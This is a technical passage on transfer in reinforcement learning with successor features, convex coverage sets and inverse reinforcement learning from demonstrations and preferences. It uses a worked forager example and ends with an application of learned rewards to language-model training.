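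Suppose the network predicts 1.3 for road A and 0.6 for road C. Both limits for road A are 1, so the correction lowers its value to 1. It raises road C's value to 0.9. But if the mixed exit yields (0.4, 0.4) and the network predicts 1.5 for road C, that prediction is within the limits, so the correction leaves it unchanged and the forager still takes the wrong road. If the forager uses only its old policies with accurate successor features, the correction changes nothing, because their values are already within the limits.

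Kim and Kim's team tested the method on an 11-by-11 grid containing 20 objects of two or four types. They trained on tasks that rewarded one type at a time, then tested every combination of +1 and −1. The limits changed the chosen action in about 22% of cases with two types and about 21% with four. Constrained GPI scored notably higher than ordinary GPI with the same networks. It also did better in a 3D room where agents trained on goals in one part and had to reach goals elsewhere, though every method did much worse when the test goals were further away than any in training.

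Kim and colleagues point out that the upper limit becomes loose if the old tasks have very low minimum rewards. For example, with a lowest reward of −1 and γ = 0.99, the lowest possible return is −100, so a coefficient of −1 adds 100 to the upper limit. The predictions for the old tasks must also be accurate, since the limits depend on them.

### Continuous actions

The GPI rule requires the agent to compare all its actions. This is easy with four directions of movement, but a robot that can apply any torque to each of its joints has infinitely many actions. Limiting each joint to three torques gives nine actions for an arm with two joints and 2,187 for an arm with seven.

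Liu and Ahmad instead have the agent draw one action from each old policy and take the one with the highest value. GPI is still guaranteed to be no worse than the old policies if the values are exact, because the proof compares the agent's choice only with actions the old policies would take. But the agent can no longer find an action that none of its old policies would take, so it would miss the mixed exit at the junction.

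Their experiments with a simulated point mass show a similar problem. One policy learns to reduce the distance to a target along the x-axis, so its force along the y-axis is arbitrary. Another learns the reverse. The agent should move sensibly along both axes, but it has to take the whole action from one policy or the other, so one of the two forces is always arbitrary. Liu and Ahmad got better results by estimating how strongly each component of the action affects each feature, and combining the policies component by component. But the estimates were often noisy, and on a single task their agents did worse than an ordinary agent trained only for that task.

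### Early experiments

Barreto and colleagues first tested GPI in their four-room environment, where the agent could collect 12 objects of three types. Reaching a goal in the farthest room earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. A new task began every 20,000 steps, with a random value between −1 and 1 for each object type.

The experiment compared an agent using successor features and GPI with two others. One used Q-learning, a standard method for learning optimal action values, and learned each task from scratch. The other used probabilistic policy reuse, which sometimes follows an old policy while learning a new one and favours old policies that have earned more reward. On average, policy reuse earned about twice as much reward as Q-learning, and successor features with GPI earned more than twice as much as policy reuse.

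With GPI, the agent stayed ahead of policy reuse throughout. When the researchers switched GPI off and kept only the current successor features, the agent still did better at first, but the two methods eventually reached the same level. The advantage also survived imperfect features to some extent, as performance declined gradually when the researchers added 15 worthless objects of six new types or put random noise in the features.

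A second experiment used a simulated robot arm with two joints. The agent trained on reaching four targets, for 200,000 steps each, and the researchers tested it on eight other targets it had never trained on. Its return on each training target quickly became nearly optimal, and its performance on the test targets improved at the same time. But the features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the agent had already learned to predict the quantities that the test tasks would reward. The experiment therefore tested whether the agent could reuse four policies under new weights, but didn't test whether it could handle new features.

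The 2018 experiments used a 3D room that the agent saw only through 84-by-84-pixel images. The room held five objects of each of four types, and the agent had a minute to collect the good ones and avoid the bad. After training on a set of base tasks, the agent only had to estimate the weights of a new task, and it performed well almost immediately. Agents that learned each new task by Q-learning took far longer, though on some tasks they eventually caught up or did better. An agent that used GPI and also learned a specialized policy for the new task outperformed the others on almost all tasks.

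GPI also did well when some objects had negative values, although all the rewards in the base tasks had been positive. In another test, the third and fourth object types always had equal value in the base tasks, so no weighted sum of those tasks' rewards could give them different values. This hurt performance on some tasks where their values differed, but the effect was generally small.

Barreto and colleagues warn that a library of policies may not be useful even if weighted sums of its base tasks' rewards can express every task. If all the rewards in their base tasks had been negative instead of positive, weighted sums of them could still have expressed the same tasks. But standing still would have been optimal in every base task, and policies that stand still would be little help in collecting anything. They left open how to choose a set of policies that works well across all tasks.

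## How many policies are enough for every weighted sum

GPI missed the best plan at the fork because neither policy in its library would take the mixed exit. A bigger library would help, but it isn't obvious how big it has to be. In *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, Alver and Precup (2021) reasoned that guaranteeing an optimal result requires a library with the optimal policy for every weight vector, and that this is impractical because there are infinitely many weight vectors.

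However, many weight vectors share an optimal policy. With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state. For any given weights, at least one of these policies is optimal, so a finite library is enough to cover every weighted sum.

### Policies as points and lines

A policy's feature expectations (its successor features averaged over starting states) are a list of numbers, so we can treat each policy as a point in a space with one axis per feature. At the fork there are five policies, because the forager can take road A, road B, or road C followed by one of three exits. Only the proportions between weights matter, so we can describe any task with non-negative weights by a weight of *x* on food and 1 − *x* on water:

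| Policy | Food | Water | Score | Optimal when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road A | 1 | 0 | x | x is at least 0.72 |
| Road B | 0 | 1 | 1 − x | x is at most 0.28 |
| Road C, mixed exit | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | x is between 0.28 and 0.72 |
| Road C, food exit | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9x | never |
| Road C, water exit | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9(1 − x) | never |

If we plot each policy's score against *x*, we get a straight line. The best achievable score at each *x* is the height of the highest line there, so the best score as a function of the weights is the upper envelope of the lines. From left to right, the envelope falls along road B's line, stays level at 0.72, and then rises along road A's line. With more features, the lines become planes, but the best score is still their upper envelope.

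The convex coverage set consists of the policies on this envelope. A policy π belongs to the set if some weight vector *w* satisfies ψ^π·w ≥ ψ^π′·w for every other policy π′, where ψ^π denotes the feature expectations of π.

A library with only the food and water policies is optimal when *x* is at most 0.28 or at least 0.72. Between those values it scores below the optimum, and the loss is largest at equal weights, where it scores 0.5 instead of 0.72. This loss of 0.22 is half the 0.44 we found under weights (1, 1), because the weights here are half as large.

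Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, proved that GPI with a convex coverage set is optimal for every weight vector considered. This follows from the GPI theorem, since the set contains an optimal policy for each of those weight vectors.

The number of policies needed depends on which weight vectors we allow. Alegre and colleagues use non-negative weights that sum to 1. They write that this loses no generality because rescaling a reward doesn't change which policies are optimal, but rescaling can't make a negative weight positive. Under weights (−1, −1), the forager is penalized for both food and water but has to take something. Its best plan is to take road C and then either the food exit or the water exit, which delays the penalty by a step and scores −0.9 instead of −1. Neither of these policies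 is on the envelope for non-negative weights. If we allow every weight vector, all five policies belong to the set. The designer can represent negative weights with non-negative ones by adding a negated copy of each feature, but that doubles the number of features.

### Finding the set one task at a time

In larger environments, an agent can't list every policy to see which ones are on the envelope. Alegre and colleagues find those policies with SFOLS (successor features optimistic linear support), which trains on a sequence of carefully chosen tasks. It adapts a method that Diederik Roijers and others developed for problems with several objectives.

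SFOLS begins with the tasks that reward a single feature, which at the fork produce the food policy and the water policy. It then searches for corner weights, where the envelope of the current library changes slope because two or more policies tie. With these two policies, the only corner weight is at x = 0.5.

Next, SFOLS estimates how much a new policy could gain at each corner weight. As in constrained GPI, the optimal values of the solved tasks set an upper limit, which is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 at equal weights. The library scores 0.5 there, so the possible gain is 0.5. SFOLS then trains a policy at the corner weight with the largest possible gain. Here it finds the mixed policy, which scores 0.72.

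Adding the mixed policy creates new corner weights at x = 0.28 and x = 0.72. The task at x = 0.72 is 0.44 of the food task plus 0.56 of the equal-weights task. Both are already solved, so no policy can score more than 0.44 × 1 + 0.56 × 0.72, or about 0.84. The library scores 0.72, so the possible gain is about 0.12. Training at either corner weight finds no better policy. SFOLS then has no corner weights left to try, so it stops after five training runs with three policies.

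It can ignore all other weights because of a theorem Cheng proved in 1988. Between two neighbouring corner weights, the library's score is a straight line, while the best achievable score is either straight or curves upwards, so the gap between them is largest at one end. If the library achieves the best score at every corner weight, it therefore does so at all other weights too.

SFOLS always stops after finitely many rounds, and the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to the number of policies in the set plus the number of corner weights. If each training run comes within ε of optimal, the finished library is also within ε of optimal on every task. The agent can also stop early with a known limit on its loss. The forager can lose at most 0.5 on any task after two policies, and at most 0.12 after three.

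Alegre and colleagues also proved that, with an incomplete library, GPI's worst loss is no greater than the worst loss from following the best old policy for each task. At the fork with two policies, this bound is 0.22, while the older bound, based on the distance between weight vectors, is 16.

They tested SFOLS on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard problem that trades off the value of a treasure against the time a submarine needs to reach it. The convex coverage set has ten policies, one for each treasure, and SFOLS took 13 rounds to find them all. But GPI was optimal for every weight vector after three rounds, with three policies. So although a convex coverage set is enough for GPI to be optimal, GPI sometimes needs far fewer policies. With a simulated robot arm and four targets, SFOLS solved the problem in five rounds. Training on randomly chosen tasks still hadn't matched it after three times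 as many rounds.

### The same problem under another name

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, an agent's reward is a list of numbers, such as a robot's speed and its energy use. A utility function combines the returns on these objectives into a single score. Alegre and colleagues showed that if the utility function is a weighted sum, this is the same problem as transfer with successor features.

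The proof mostly consists of matching definitions. Let each objective's reward be one of the reward features. The expected return on each objective is then the corresponding successor feature. The two problems therefore have the same optimal policy for each weight vector and the same convex coverage set, and any algorithm that solves one also solves the other.

The equivalence does not extend to other utility functions. For example, if the user's utility is the smaller of two returns, a convex coverage set may not contain the best policy. It can also leave out policies on the Pareto frontier, which are those that no other policy beats on one objective without doing worse on another. The forager's trip C, with 4 units each of food and water, is on the frontier but can be left out because its weighted sum is 4 for every *x*, while the better of trips A and B always scores at least 5.

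### Other ways to choose a library

Alver and Precup train one policy per feature, with a positive weight on that feature and negative weights on all the others. The forager's food policy, for example, would avoid water. Each policy collects only its own feature, so its successor features have a single nonzero entry. The GPI value of an action is therefore the largest wᵢψᵢ, so GPI seeks items with positive weights and avoids those with negative weights. Alver and Precup prove that GPI earns the highest possible total reward for every weight vector, including negative ones, with only as many policies as features.

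This requires strong assumptions. The environment must be deterministic, and there is no discounting, so a policy that takes twice as long to collect the same items counts as equally good. Each feature must be either zero or a fixed positive amount. For each feature, there must also be a route that visits every place with that feature without collecting any other. The fork fails this last condition because no route visits both road A and the exits of road C. The independent policies there are only roads A and B, so GPI still misses the mixed exit. The proof's conclusion that GPI obtains every feature with a positive weight also seems to assume that going after one item never puts another out of reach.

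In a grid world with two types of item, GPI with two independent policies did well on all 17 test tasks. GPI with policies trained on weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) did badly when one type had a negative weight, presumably because neither policy had learned to avoid anything. The independent policies still did better when Alver and Precup made the agent's moves slip 12.5% or 25% of the time. But they did poorly when Alegre and colleagues tested them in a four-room grid world with discounting, which the method was not designed for.

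Another approach is to choose policies for the worst-case task. *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward* (Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) assumes only that tasks share the same dynamics and have rewards that are linear in known, bounded features. Its algorithm finds the weight vector, of length at most 1, for which the library's best policy scores lowest. It then trains a policy for those weights, adds it to the library and repeats. The worst-case score strictly improves every round, and when the algorithm stops, no single additional policy could improve it. The worst-case guarantee also holds for GPI.

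On 500 random tasks in a grid world, a library of four such policies reached an average score of 0.1. Two simpler ways of choosing training tasks needed seven and nine policies to reach that score.

But the choice of policy may make little difference on the worst task. Suppose that exactly one of *d* features equals 1 at each step, and all have the same negative weight. Then every policy gets the same return. Zahavy and colleagues use this case to show that, with such features, no library can have a worst-case score above −1/√d when returns are scaled by 1 − γ.

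The fork has a similar problem. Every policy there collects something, so the worst task always has at least one negative weight. The mixed policy is optimal only when both weights are positive, so the algorithm will never train that policy unless its random initial weights favour it. The forager would be ready for tasks in which it can only limit its losses, but would still earn 1 instead of 1.44 when it wants both food and water.

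Alver and Precup found that the starting weights strongly affected which policies this algorithm produced. Alegre and colleagues used only non-negative weights in their experiments. In the four-room grid world, the algorithm's library of policies was the best for the first five rounds but then stopped improving.

### When there are many features

Suppose the forager walks past ten stalls and takes one of two goods at each. If every good has its own feature, there are 20 features and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose. Each way is optimal when the weights reward only the goods it takes. The convex coverage set therefore has 1,024 policies, and every extra stall doubles that number.

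Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) note in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* that this exponential growth is common and makes existing algorithms hard to scale. The number of corner weights also grows exponentially in general, so SFOLS would scale poorly if each state had its own feature.

GPI doesn't always need the whole set. At the stalls, a single policy is enough, because each choice takes one step and has no effect on later stalls. The 2025 method, Option Keyboard Basis, searches for a smaller set of policies that still covers every linear task when a learned controller can change the weights from state to state. In simulated robot-arm tests, its advantage over SFOLS grew as the number of features rose from two to eight.

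An agent can also do without a stored library. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* presents MORL-FB, which trains one system to handle all weight vectors. It builds on forward-backward representations, a method for learning policies for any reward without seeing rewards during training. A backward network B turns each state into a list of numbers, and the agent encodes a reward *r* as the average of B times *r* over its experience:

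z = E[B(s) r]

A forward network F then predicts action values as Q(s, a, z) = F(s, a, z)·z. F serves as the successor features and z as the weights, but the agent learns the features itself. If the reward is a weighted sum φ·w, then z = E[B(s)φᵀ]w, so the agent can convert any weight vector into z with one matrix multiplication.

The difficulty is deciding which values of *z* to train on. If *z* has 50 entries but there are only two reward features, the tasks of interest lie on a two-dimensional slice of a 50-dimensional space. The original method drew *z* at random from the whole space, so most of its training was on irrelevant rewards. Training only on the slice gives the agent too little variety, especially early in training. MORL-FB estimates *z* from small random batches of experience, so that *z* varies around the relevant values. MORL-FB also trains F to match the rewards the agent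 observes.

On simulated walking robots with up to five objectives, MORL-FB had the best or nearly the best average score on every task. It also beat each rival, including SFOLS, on more than half of the weight vectors tested. The comparison with SFOLS is not entirely fair, since SFOLS was designed for discrete actions and the researchers had to adapt it. More relevant to exponential growth, MORL-FB lost little performance when it trained on only one weight vector per objective plus one that weighted all objectives equally, while two leading rivals got notably worse.

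However, MORL-FB has no guarantee like that of SFOLS. Using one system also doesn't reduce the number of different policies that the weights may require. The researchers add that MORL-FB needs better exploration in complex environments and where rewards are rare.

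## Inferring the weights from demonstrations

The methods so far need a weight vector, which the user supplies or the agent estimates from observed rewards. Sometimes neither is possible, but someone can show the agent what to do. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of driving, which involves trading off following distance, speed, lane choice and many other factors. They write that they can drive competently but do not believe they could specify a reward function for the task of driving well.

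Inverse reinforcement learning infers from behaviour a reward that would explain it. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, and that the expert tries to maximize it but may not succeed.

### Matching the expert's averages

Let μ(π) be the feature expectations of a policy π, and μ_E those of the expert. Since the value of π under a linear reward is w·μ(π), two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value for every *w*. If their feature expectations are within a distance ε of each other, then for every *w* of length at most 1,

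|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. If the expert's features average (4, 4) and the learner's average (3.9, 4.1), their values differ by at most about 0.14 for any expert weight vector of length at most 1. The learner can therefore perform nearly as well as the expert without learning the expert's weights.

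Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm finds a policy with nearly the same feature expectations as the expert:

1. Estimate μ_E by averaging the discounted feature totals of the demonstrations. Pick any starting policy and call its feature expectations μ̄.
2. Set the weights to the gap, w = μ_E − μ̄. If the length of the gap is at most ε, stop.
3. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find an optimal policy for these weights, and compute its feature expectations μ.
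4. Draw a line from μ̄ to μ, move μ̄ to the point on that line closest to μ_E, and return to step 2.

In symbols, the fourth step is

μ̄ ← μ̄ + [(μ − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ − μ̄‖²] (μ − μ̄)

The new policy is optimal for the current weights, so its feature expectations lie at least as far in the direction of the gap as the expert's do. The line from the old μ̄ to the new policy's feature expectations therefore passes closer to μ_E than the old μ̄ was. Every μ̄ is a weighted average of the feature expectations of the policies found so far. The agent can achieve it by picking one of these policies at random at the start of each episode, with probabilities equal to the averaging weights, and following it to the end.

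With *k* features, each between 0 and 1, the number of rounds is at most on the order of k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1 − γ)ε)). A sample of 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ) demonstrations is enough to get within ε of the expert with probability 1 − δ. For two features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and 95% confidence, that is about 1,750 demonstrations.

In practice, far fewer demonstrations can be enough. Abbeel and Ng drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, ranging from careful driving to hitting as many cars as possible. The careful driver spent 60% of the time in the right lane and 20% in the middle lane. The learned policy spent 60% and 23% of the time in those lanes, with almost no collisions. For the driver who aimed at other cars, the algorithm gave collisions a positive weight. However, Abbeel and Ng picked each policy by inspection from those found in 30 rounds, and they had no true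 reward to score the results against.

### An expert who always takes trip C

Return to the forager's four trips: 10 units of food (A), 10 of water (B), 4 of each (C) and staying at home (D). Suppose the expert always takes trip C, because the user wants at least 3 units of each good. Starting from D, the projection algorithm proceeds as follows:

| Round | Current average μ̄ | Weights (the gap) | Length of gap | Best trip |
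|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (4, 4) | 5.66 | A (tied with B) |
| 2 | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | 4 | B |
| 3 | (2.62, 3.45) | (1.38, 0.55) | 1.49 | A |
| 4 | (3.54, 3.02) | (0.46, 0.98) | 1.08 | B |

The gap keeps shrinking, and the mix approaches 40% A, 40% B and 20% D. That mix averages 0.4 × 10 = 4 units of food and 4 of water, the same as the expert. But no trip in the mix brings back both goods, so the learner never meets the user's request, which the expert meets on every trip.

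The algorithm never adds trip C because no weights make C the best trip, except (0, 0), under which all four options tie. As we saw with convex coverage sets, A or B beats C under all other non-negative weights. If one weight is negative and the other is positive, the trip that brings only the positively weighted good beats C. If one weight is negative and the other is zero or negative, staying at home beats C. The learner could end up with C only if C happened to be its starting policy.

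The guarantee still holds because the mix is exactly as good as C under every linear reward, but the user's request is not a linear reward. Abbeel and Ng note that if the true reward is close to linear, the learner's loss is at most proportional to the remaining error, but this bound is too loose to help here. Suppose a trip is worth 1 point if it meets the request and 0 otherwise. The best linear approximation, with a weight of 1/18 on each good, is off by 0.56 for trips A, B and C. The resulting bound allows a loss of up to 1.11 points, which is more than the 1 point a trip can be worth.

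Abbeel and Ng also suggest that a designer could inspect the policies and choose one by hand. Here the designer would choose among A, B and D.

### Doing better than the expert

A learner that matches the expert's average feature values also inherits the expert's mistakes. Syed and Schapire point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that the learner's performance is guaranteed to be close to the expert's, even when the expert performs badly.

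Their alternative assumes that the designer knows, for each feature, whether more of it is good or bad. The designer can then flip the sign of the bad ones, so that all the weights are non-negative, and scale the weights to sum to 1. Syed and Schapire treat learning as a game in which the learner picks a mix of policies ψ, and an opponent picks the weights that make the learner look worst compared with the expert. The value of the game is

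v* = max_ψ min_w [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E]

This value is never negative, because by von Neumann's minimax theorem it stays the same if the opponent moves first, and a learner who already knows the weights can pick an optimal policy, which does at least as well as the expert's. If v* is positive, the learner can beat the expert whatever the true weights are.

To find such a mix, their algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round, it finds an optimal policy for the current weights, then lowers the relative weight of features on which that policy did well compared with the expert. It returns an equal mix of all the policies it found. The number of rounds grows with ln k, while the projection algorithm's bound grows with k ln k.

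For the expert who takes trip C, the first round produces trip A. Water then gets more weight, so the second round produces trip B, and the algorithm keeps alternating between the two. An even mix of A and B averages (5, 5), which beats the expert by 1 unit of each good, so v* = 1. Under the method's assumptions, taking trip C is a mistake, which the learner corrects. The resulting forager collects more than the expert on average but never brings back both goods from the same trip.

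### Many weights for one behaviour

Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the expert's reward. This does no harm if the agent only has to do the same task in the same environment, but it can be a problem if the agent uses the inferred weights elsewhere.

Suppose a different expert always takes trip A. Weights of (1, 0) explain this, but so do (2, 0), because doubling the weights doesn't change which trip is best, and (0, 0), because then every trip is equally good. The weights (1, 0.9) and (1, −5) also make A the best trip. Now suppose trip A is no longer available. Under (1, 0.9) the forager should take trip B, under (1, 0) it should take trip C, and under (1, −5) it should stay at home. We can't infer from the demonstrations of trip A whether the expert likes water, dislikes it or doesn't care, so we would have to watch the expert choose among other options.

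A second ambiguity, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is that many different mixes of policies can have the same feature expectations. Always taking trip C averages (4, 4), as do the mix of A, B and D and any combination of the two. Feature matching alone gives no reason to prefer one over another.

Their solution is to choose the distribution over trajectories that matches the expert's averages and is otherwise as random as possible, meaning that it has the highest entropy. In a deterministic environment, this distribution has the form

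P(trajectory) = exp(w·f) / Z

where *f* is the list of feature totals along the trajectory and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and each extra point of return makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Rescaling the weights now makes a difference, since larger weights describe a more consistent expert. When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

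The best weights are those that give the demonstrations the highest probability, and the learner can find them by gradient ascent. The gradient of the log-probability is the expert's average feature totals minus the model's, which is the same kind of gap that the projection algorithm uses as its weights. When this gap reaches zero, the averages match, so the guarantee for linear rewards applies again.

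For the expert who takes trip C, weights of (0, 0) give each trip a probability of 25%, and the model averages 3.5 units of each good. The gap is (0.5, 0.5), so both weights rise. They settle at about 0.069, with these probabilities:

| Trip | Expert | Maximum-entropy model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 29.7% |
| B | 0% | 29.7% |
| C | 100% | 25.8% |
| D (stay home) | 0% | 14.8% |

The model gives trip C hardly more probability than a random choice would. No other weights would give it more, because the fit maximizes the probability of the demonstrations and every demonstration is trip C. Raising both weights to 1 would cut C's probability to about 6%.

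Still, with this method the designer can at least see that something is wrong, because the model assigns a probability of 26% to something the expert does every time. In the projection algorithm, the gap shrinks towards zero and gives no sign of the problem. If the expert always took trip A instead, increasing the weight on food would push A's probability towards 100%.

Linear rewards can describe real behaviour fairly well. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. Each route had 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route on average, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. The next-best method, which models each turn as a separate choice, reached 77.7%, so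 most of the improvement over the fastest route did not depend on the maximum-entropy formulation.

A known flaw of models that choose turn by turn is that they can assign different probabilities to equally good routes. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first road. A turn-by-turn model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, while the maximum-entropy model gives each route one third.

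### Imitating with successor features

All these methods repeatedly compute the feature expectations of new policies, which are what successor features predict. Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021), in *Successor Feature Sets*, compute them for every possible policy at once by building, for each state, the set of all expected discounted feature totals the agent could achieve from there. Each set is convex because the agent can randomize between policies. The sets also satisfy a Bellman equation, which gives the set for one state by discounting the sets for the states each action leads to, adding the features of the current step, and including all mixtures of the results.

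Given a demonstration's feature totals, the agent can check whether they are in the set for its starting state. If they aren't, no policy can match them. Otherwise, the agent writes these target totals as a mixture of totals it can achieve after different actions, picks each action with probability equal to its share of the mixture, and updates its target. Suppose γ = 0.9, the environment is deterministic, and the target for the chosen action is (1.8, 1). If the agent collects one unit of water on this step, its target for the next step is (1.8, 0)/0.9 = (2, 0).

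The same set also provides an optimal policy for any new weights, since the agent can find its point with the highest weighted sum. But an exact description of the set can grow faster than exponentially with the number of steps. Brantley and colleagues used approximations and tested them only in small environments whose dynamics they knew, such as an 18-by-18 grid.

Brantley and colleagues' method doesn't help with trip C either. The achievable averages form a triangle with corners A, B and D, and C lies inside it. The method lets the agent reach the target in any available way, so it may take trip C or use a mix of the other trips.

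Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, consider an agent that can watch several others pursue different goals, as a self-driving car can watch the drivers around it. The agent knows neither their rewards nor which features those rewards depend on. Filos and colleagues assume that all the demonstrators share the same features φ, while each demonstrator *k* has its own weights w_k and successor features ψ_k. The agent first fits ψ_k and w_k so that they predict the demonstrator's choices:

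P(a | s) ∝ exp(ψ_k(s, a)·w_k)

It then works out the features by running the Bellman equation in reverse:

φ(s, a) ≈ ψ_k(s, a) − γψ_k(s′, a′)

For example, on the earlier walk past a stream to an orchard, the successor features, with food listed first, are (1.62, 0.9) at the first step and (1.8, 1) at the second. With γ = 0.9, the features of the first step are (1.62, 0.9) − 0.9 × (1.8, 1) = (0, 0), as expected, since the forager collects nothing on that step.

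The agent can then add the demonstrators' successor features to its policy library and use GPI to pursue its own goal. If none of the demonstrators did anything useful, it can fall back on what it learns from its own rewards. Filos and colleagues found that this approach had advantages over ordinary reinforcement learning and imitation in grid worlds, a traffic simulator and a video game.

But the inferred features are still ambiguous. Filos and colleagues prove only that the features explain the demonstrations up to potential-based shaping, which adds γh(s′) − h(s) to a feature for some function *h* of the state. Over a long trajectory these additions cancel, except for a term that depends on the starting state, so they don't affect which policy is best and can't be detected from behaviour alone. The agent's own rewards help reduce this ambiguity, because the agent has to predict them using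 the same features.

### Imitation without an adversary

Many recent methods train a second network, the adversary, to find a reward under which the expert beats the learner by as much as possible, while the learner tries to do well on that reward. This resembles Syed and Schapire's game, but training two networks against each other is often unstable. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, observe that the adversary is unnecessary if rewards are linear and the weights have bounded length. The weights that separate the expert from the learner most clearly simply point along the gap between their successor features, averaged over starting states:

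w ∝ ψ^E − ψ^π

These are the same weights as in the projection algorithm, but Jain and colleagues do not solve a full reinforcement learning problem for each new *w*. They change the policy slightly in the direction that increases ψ^π·w, then recompute the gap. They learn the features during training. Because these features depend only on states, the method doesn't need the expert's actions, which would allow imitation from video or motion capture.

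They tested the method on ten simulated control tasks, such as making a four-legged robot walk, using a single demonstration of each. Averaged over tasks, its normalized return was 16% higher than its competitors', some of which, unlike it, used the expert's actions. It did almost as well with an older and weaker learning algorithm, while the adversarial methods did worse. Of the six ways they tried to learn features, training the features to predict the next state worked best.

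The experts in these tests were agents trained on the tasks' rewards, and the method still has to explore to find the expert's behaviour. It would also do no better on the four trips, because the gap is zero and learning stops once the learner averages 4 units of each good, whatever mix of trips produces that average.

### Rewards for language models

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models. Its method, PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), describes each response by eight numbers: another model's ratings of how helpful and how harmless it is, the proportions of five topics, and its length. PARED trains a logistic classifier to distinguish demonstrations from the language model's own responses, using these eight features, their squares and their pairwise products.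 The reward for a response is the log of the classifier's probability that it is a demonstration.

Wiliński and colleagues note that a reward restricted to weighted sums of the features can match only the features' averages, whereas their classifier also tests the averages of the features' squares and products. For the forager, the product of food and water is 16 on trip C and 0 on the other three trips, so the classifier could distinguish the mix of A, B and D from the expert.

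The demonstrations were 4,000 responses by GPT-5.1, half written for adults and half for children. The researchers used them to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and had another language model compare the results with the original:

| Training | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 79.0% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then rewarding the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings directly | 73.8% |
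| Fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% |

Direct preference optimization here trains the model to prefer the demonstrations to its own earlier responses. Its 95% confidence interval overlaps with that of PARED after fine-tuning. The comparison with rewarding the ratings directly is more informative, because PARED uses the same ratings but learns from the demonstrations how much they should count. PARED's advantage over rewarding the ratings directly did not carry over to a second model, Gemma 3-4B, where PARED after fine-tuning won 61.8% of comparisons against the original and rewarding the ratings directly won 75.9%.

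PARED also has to keep updating its reward. When Wiliński and colleagues fitted the classifier once and froze it, the reward favoured longer responses. The average length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 532 in the demonstrations, and the win rate was only 58.1%. When they kept refitting the classifier to the model's latest responses, the length stayed near 648 tokens. The projection algorithm recomputes its weights in every round for a similar reason. Its weights reflect which features the learner currently has too little of, so a forager that kept maximizing the first round's weights would always take trip A.

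The reason PARED improved the fine-tuned model is less clear. The feature distribution moved closer to that of the demonstrations in runs that started from the original model, but further away in runs that started from the fine-tuned model, so better feature matching does not seem to explain the best result. The win rates also depend on a single judge model, and their confidence intervals do not account for variation between training runs. Despite the paper's title, all the demonstrations came from language models, so the experiments do not show how well the method would work with human demonstrations.

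## Inferring the weights from preferences

Someone who can't demonstrate a task may still be able to compare two attempts at it. Comparisons can also cover options that an expert would never take. For instance, if an expert always takes trip A, their weights could be (1, 0.9), (1, 0) or (1, −5), and we could find out which by asking them to choose between trips B and C and then between C and D.

### From answers to weights

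The standard model of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option a score, and the chance that a person prefers one option to another depends on the difference between their scores. If rewards are linear and f(τ) is the list of feature totals along a trajectory τ, then

P(τ is preferred to τ′) = σ(w·(f(τ) − f(τ′))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50%, and large negative or positive differences into probabilities near 0 or 100%. With weights of 0.2 on food and 0.1 on water, trip A scores 2 and trip C scores 1.2, so the chance of choosing A over C is σ(0.8), or 69%. Doubling both weights raises it to 83%. Larger weights describe a person who chooses more consistently, as in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and the two models agree when there are only two trajectories to choose from.

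To fit the weights, let dᵢ be the totals of the chosen option minus those of the rejected option in comparison *i*, and choose *w* to maximize Σ log σ(w·dᵢ). The gradient is Σ(1 − pᵢ)dᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the person's actual answer, so the answers with low probability affect the weights most. This is logistic regression, a convex problem that standard software solves reliably. If some weight vector predicts every answer correctly, scaling it up always improves the fit, so in practice the designer adds a penalty on large weights.

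### Choosing the next question

If the person never makes mistakes, each answer implies that w·d > 0. The weight vectors that satisfy this lie on one side of a plane through the origin, so each answer rules out the weights on the other side.

Suppose the weights are x on food and 1 − x on water, with x between 0 and 1. Trip C is always worth 4, so choosing A over C means 10x > 4, or x > 0.4. Choosing between A and B splits the range at 0.5, and choosing between B and C splits it at 0.6. Comparisons with staying at home barely narrow the range, since every trip is worth at least as much. Users with x = 0.7 and x = 0.95 would therefore make the same choice in every comparison.

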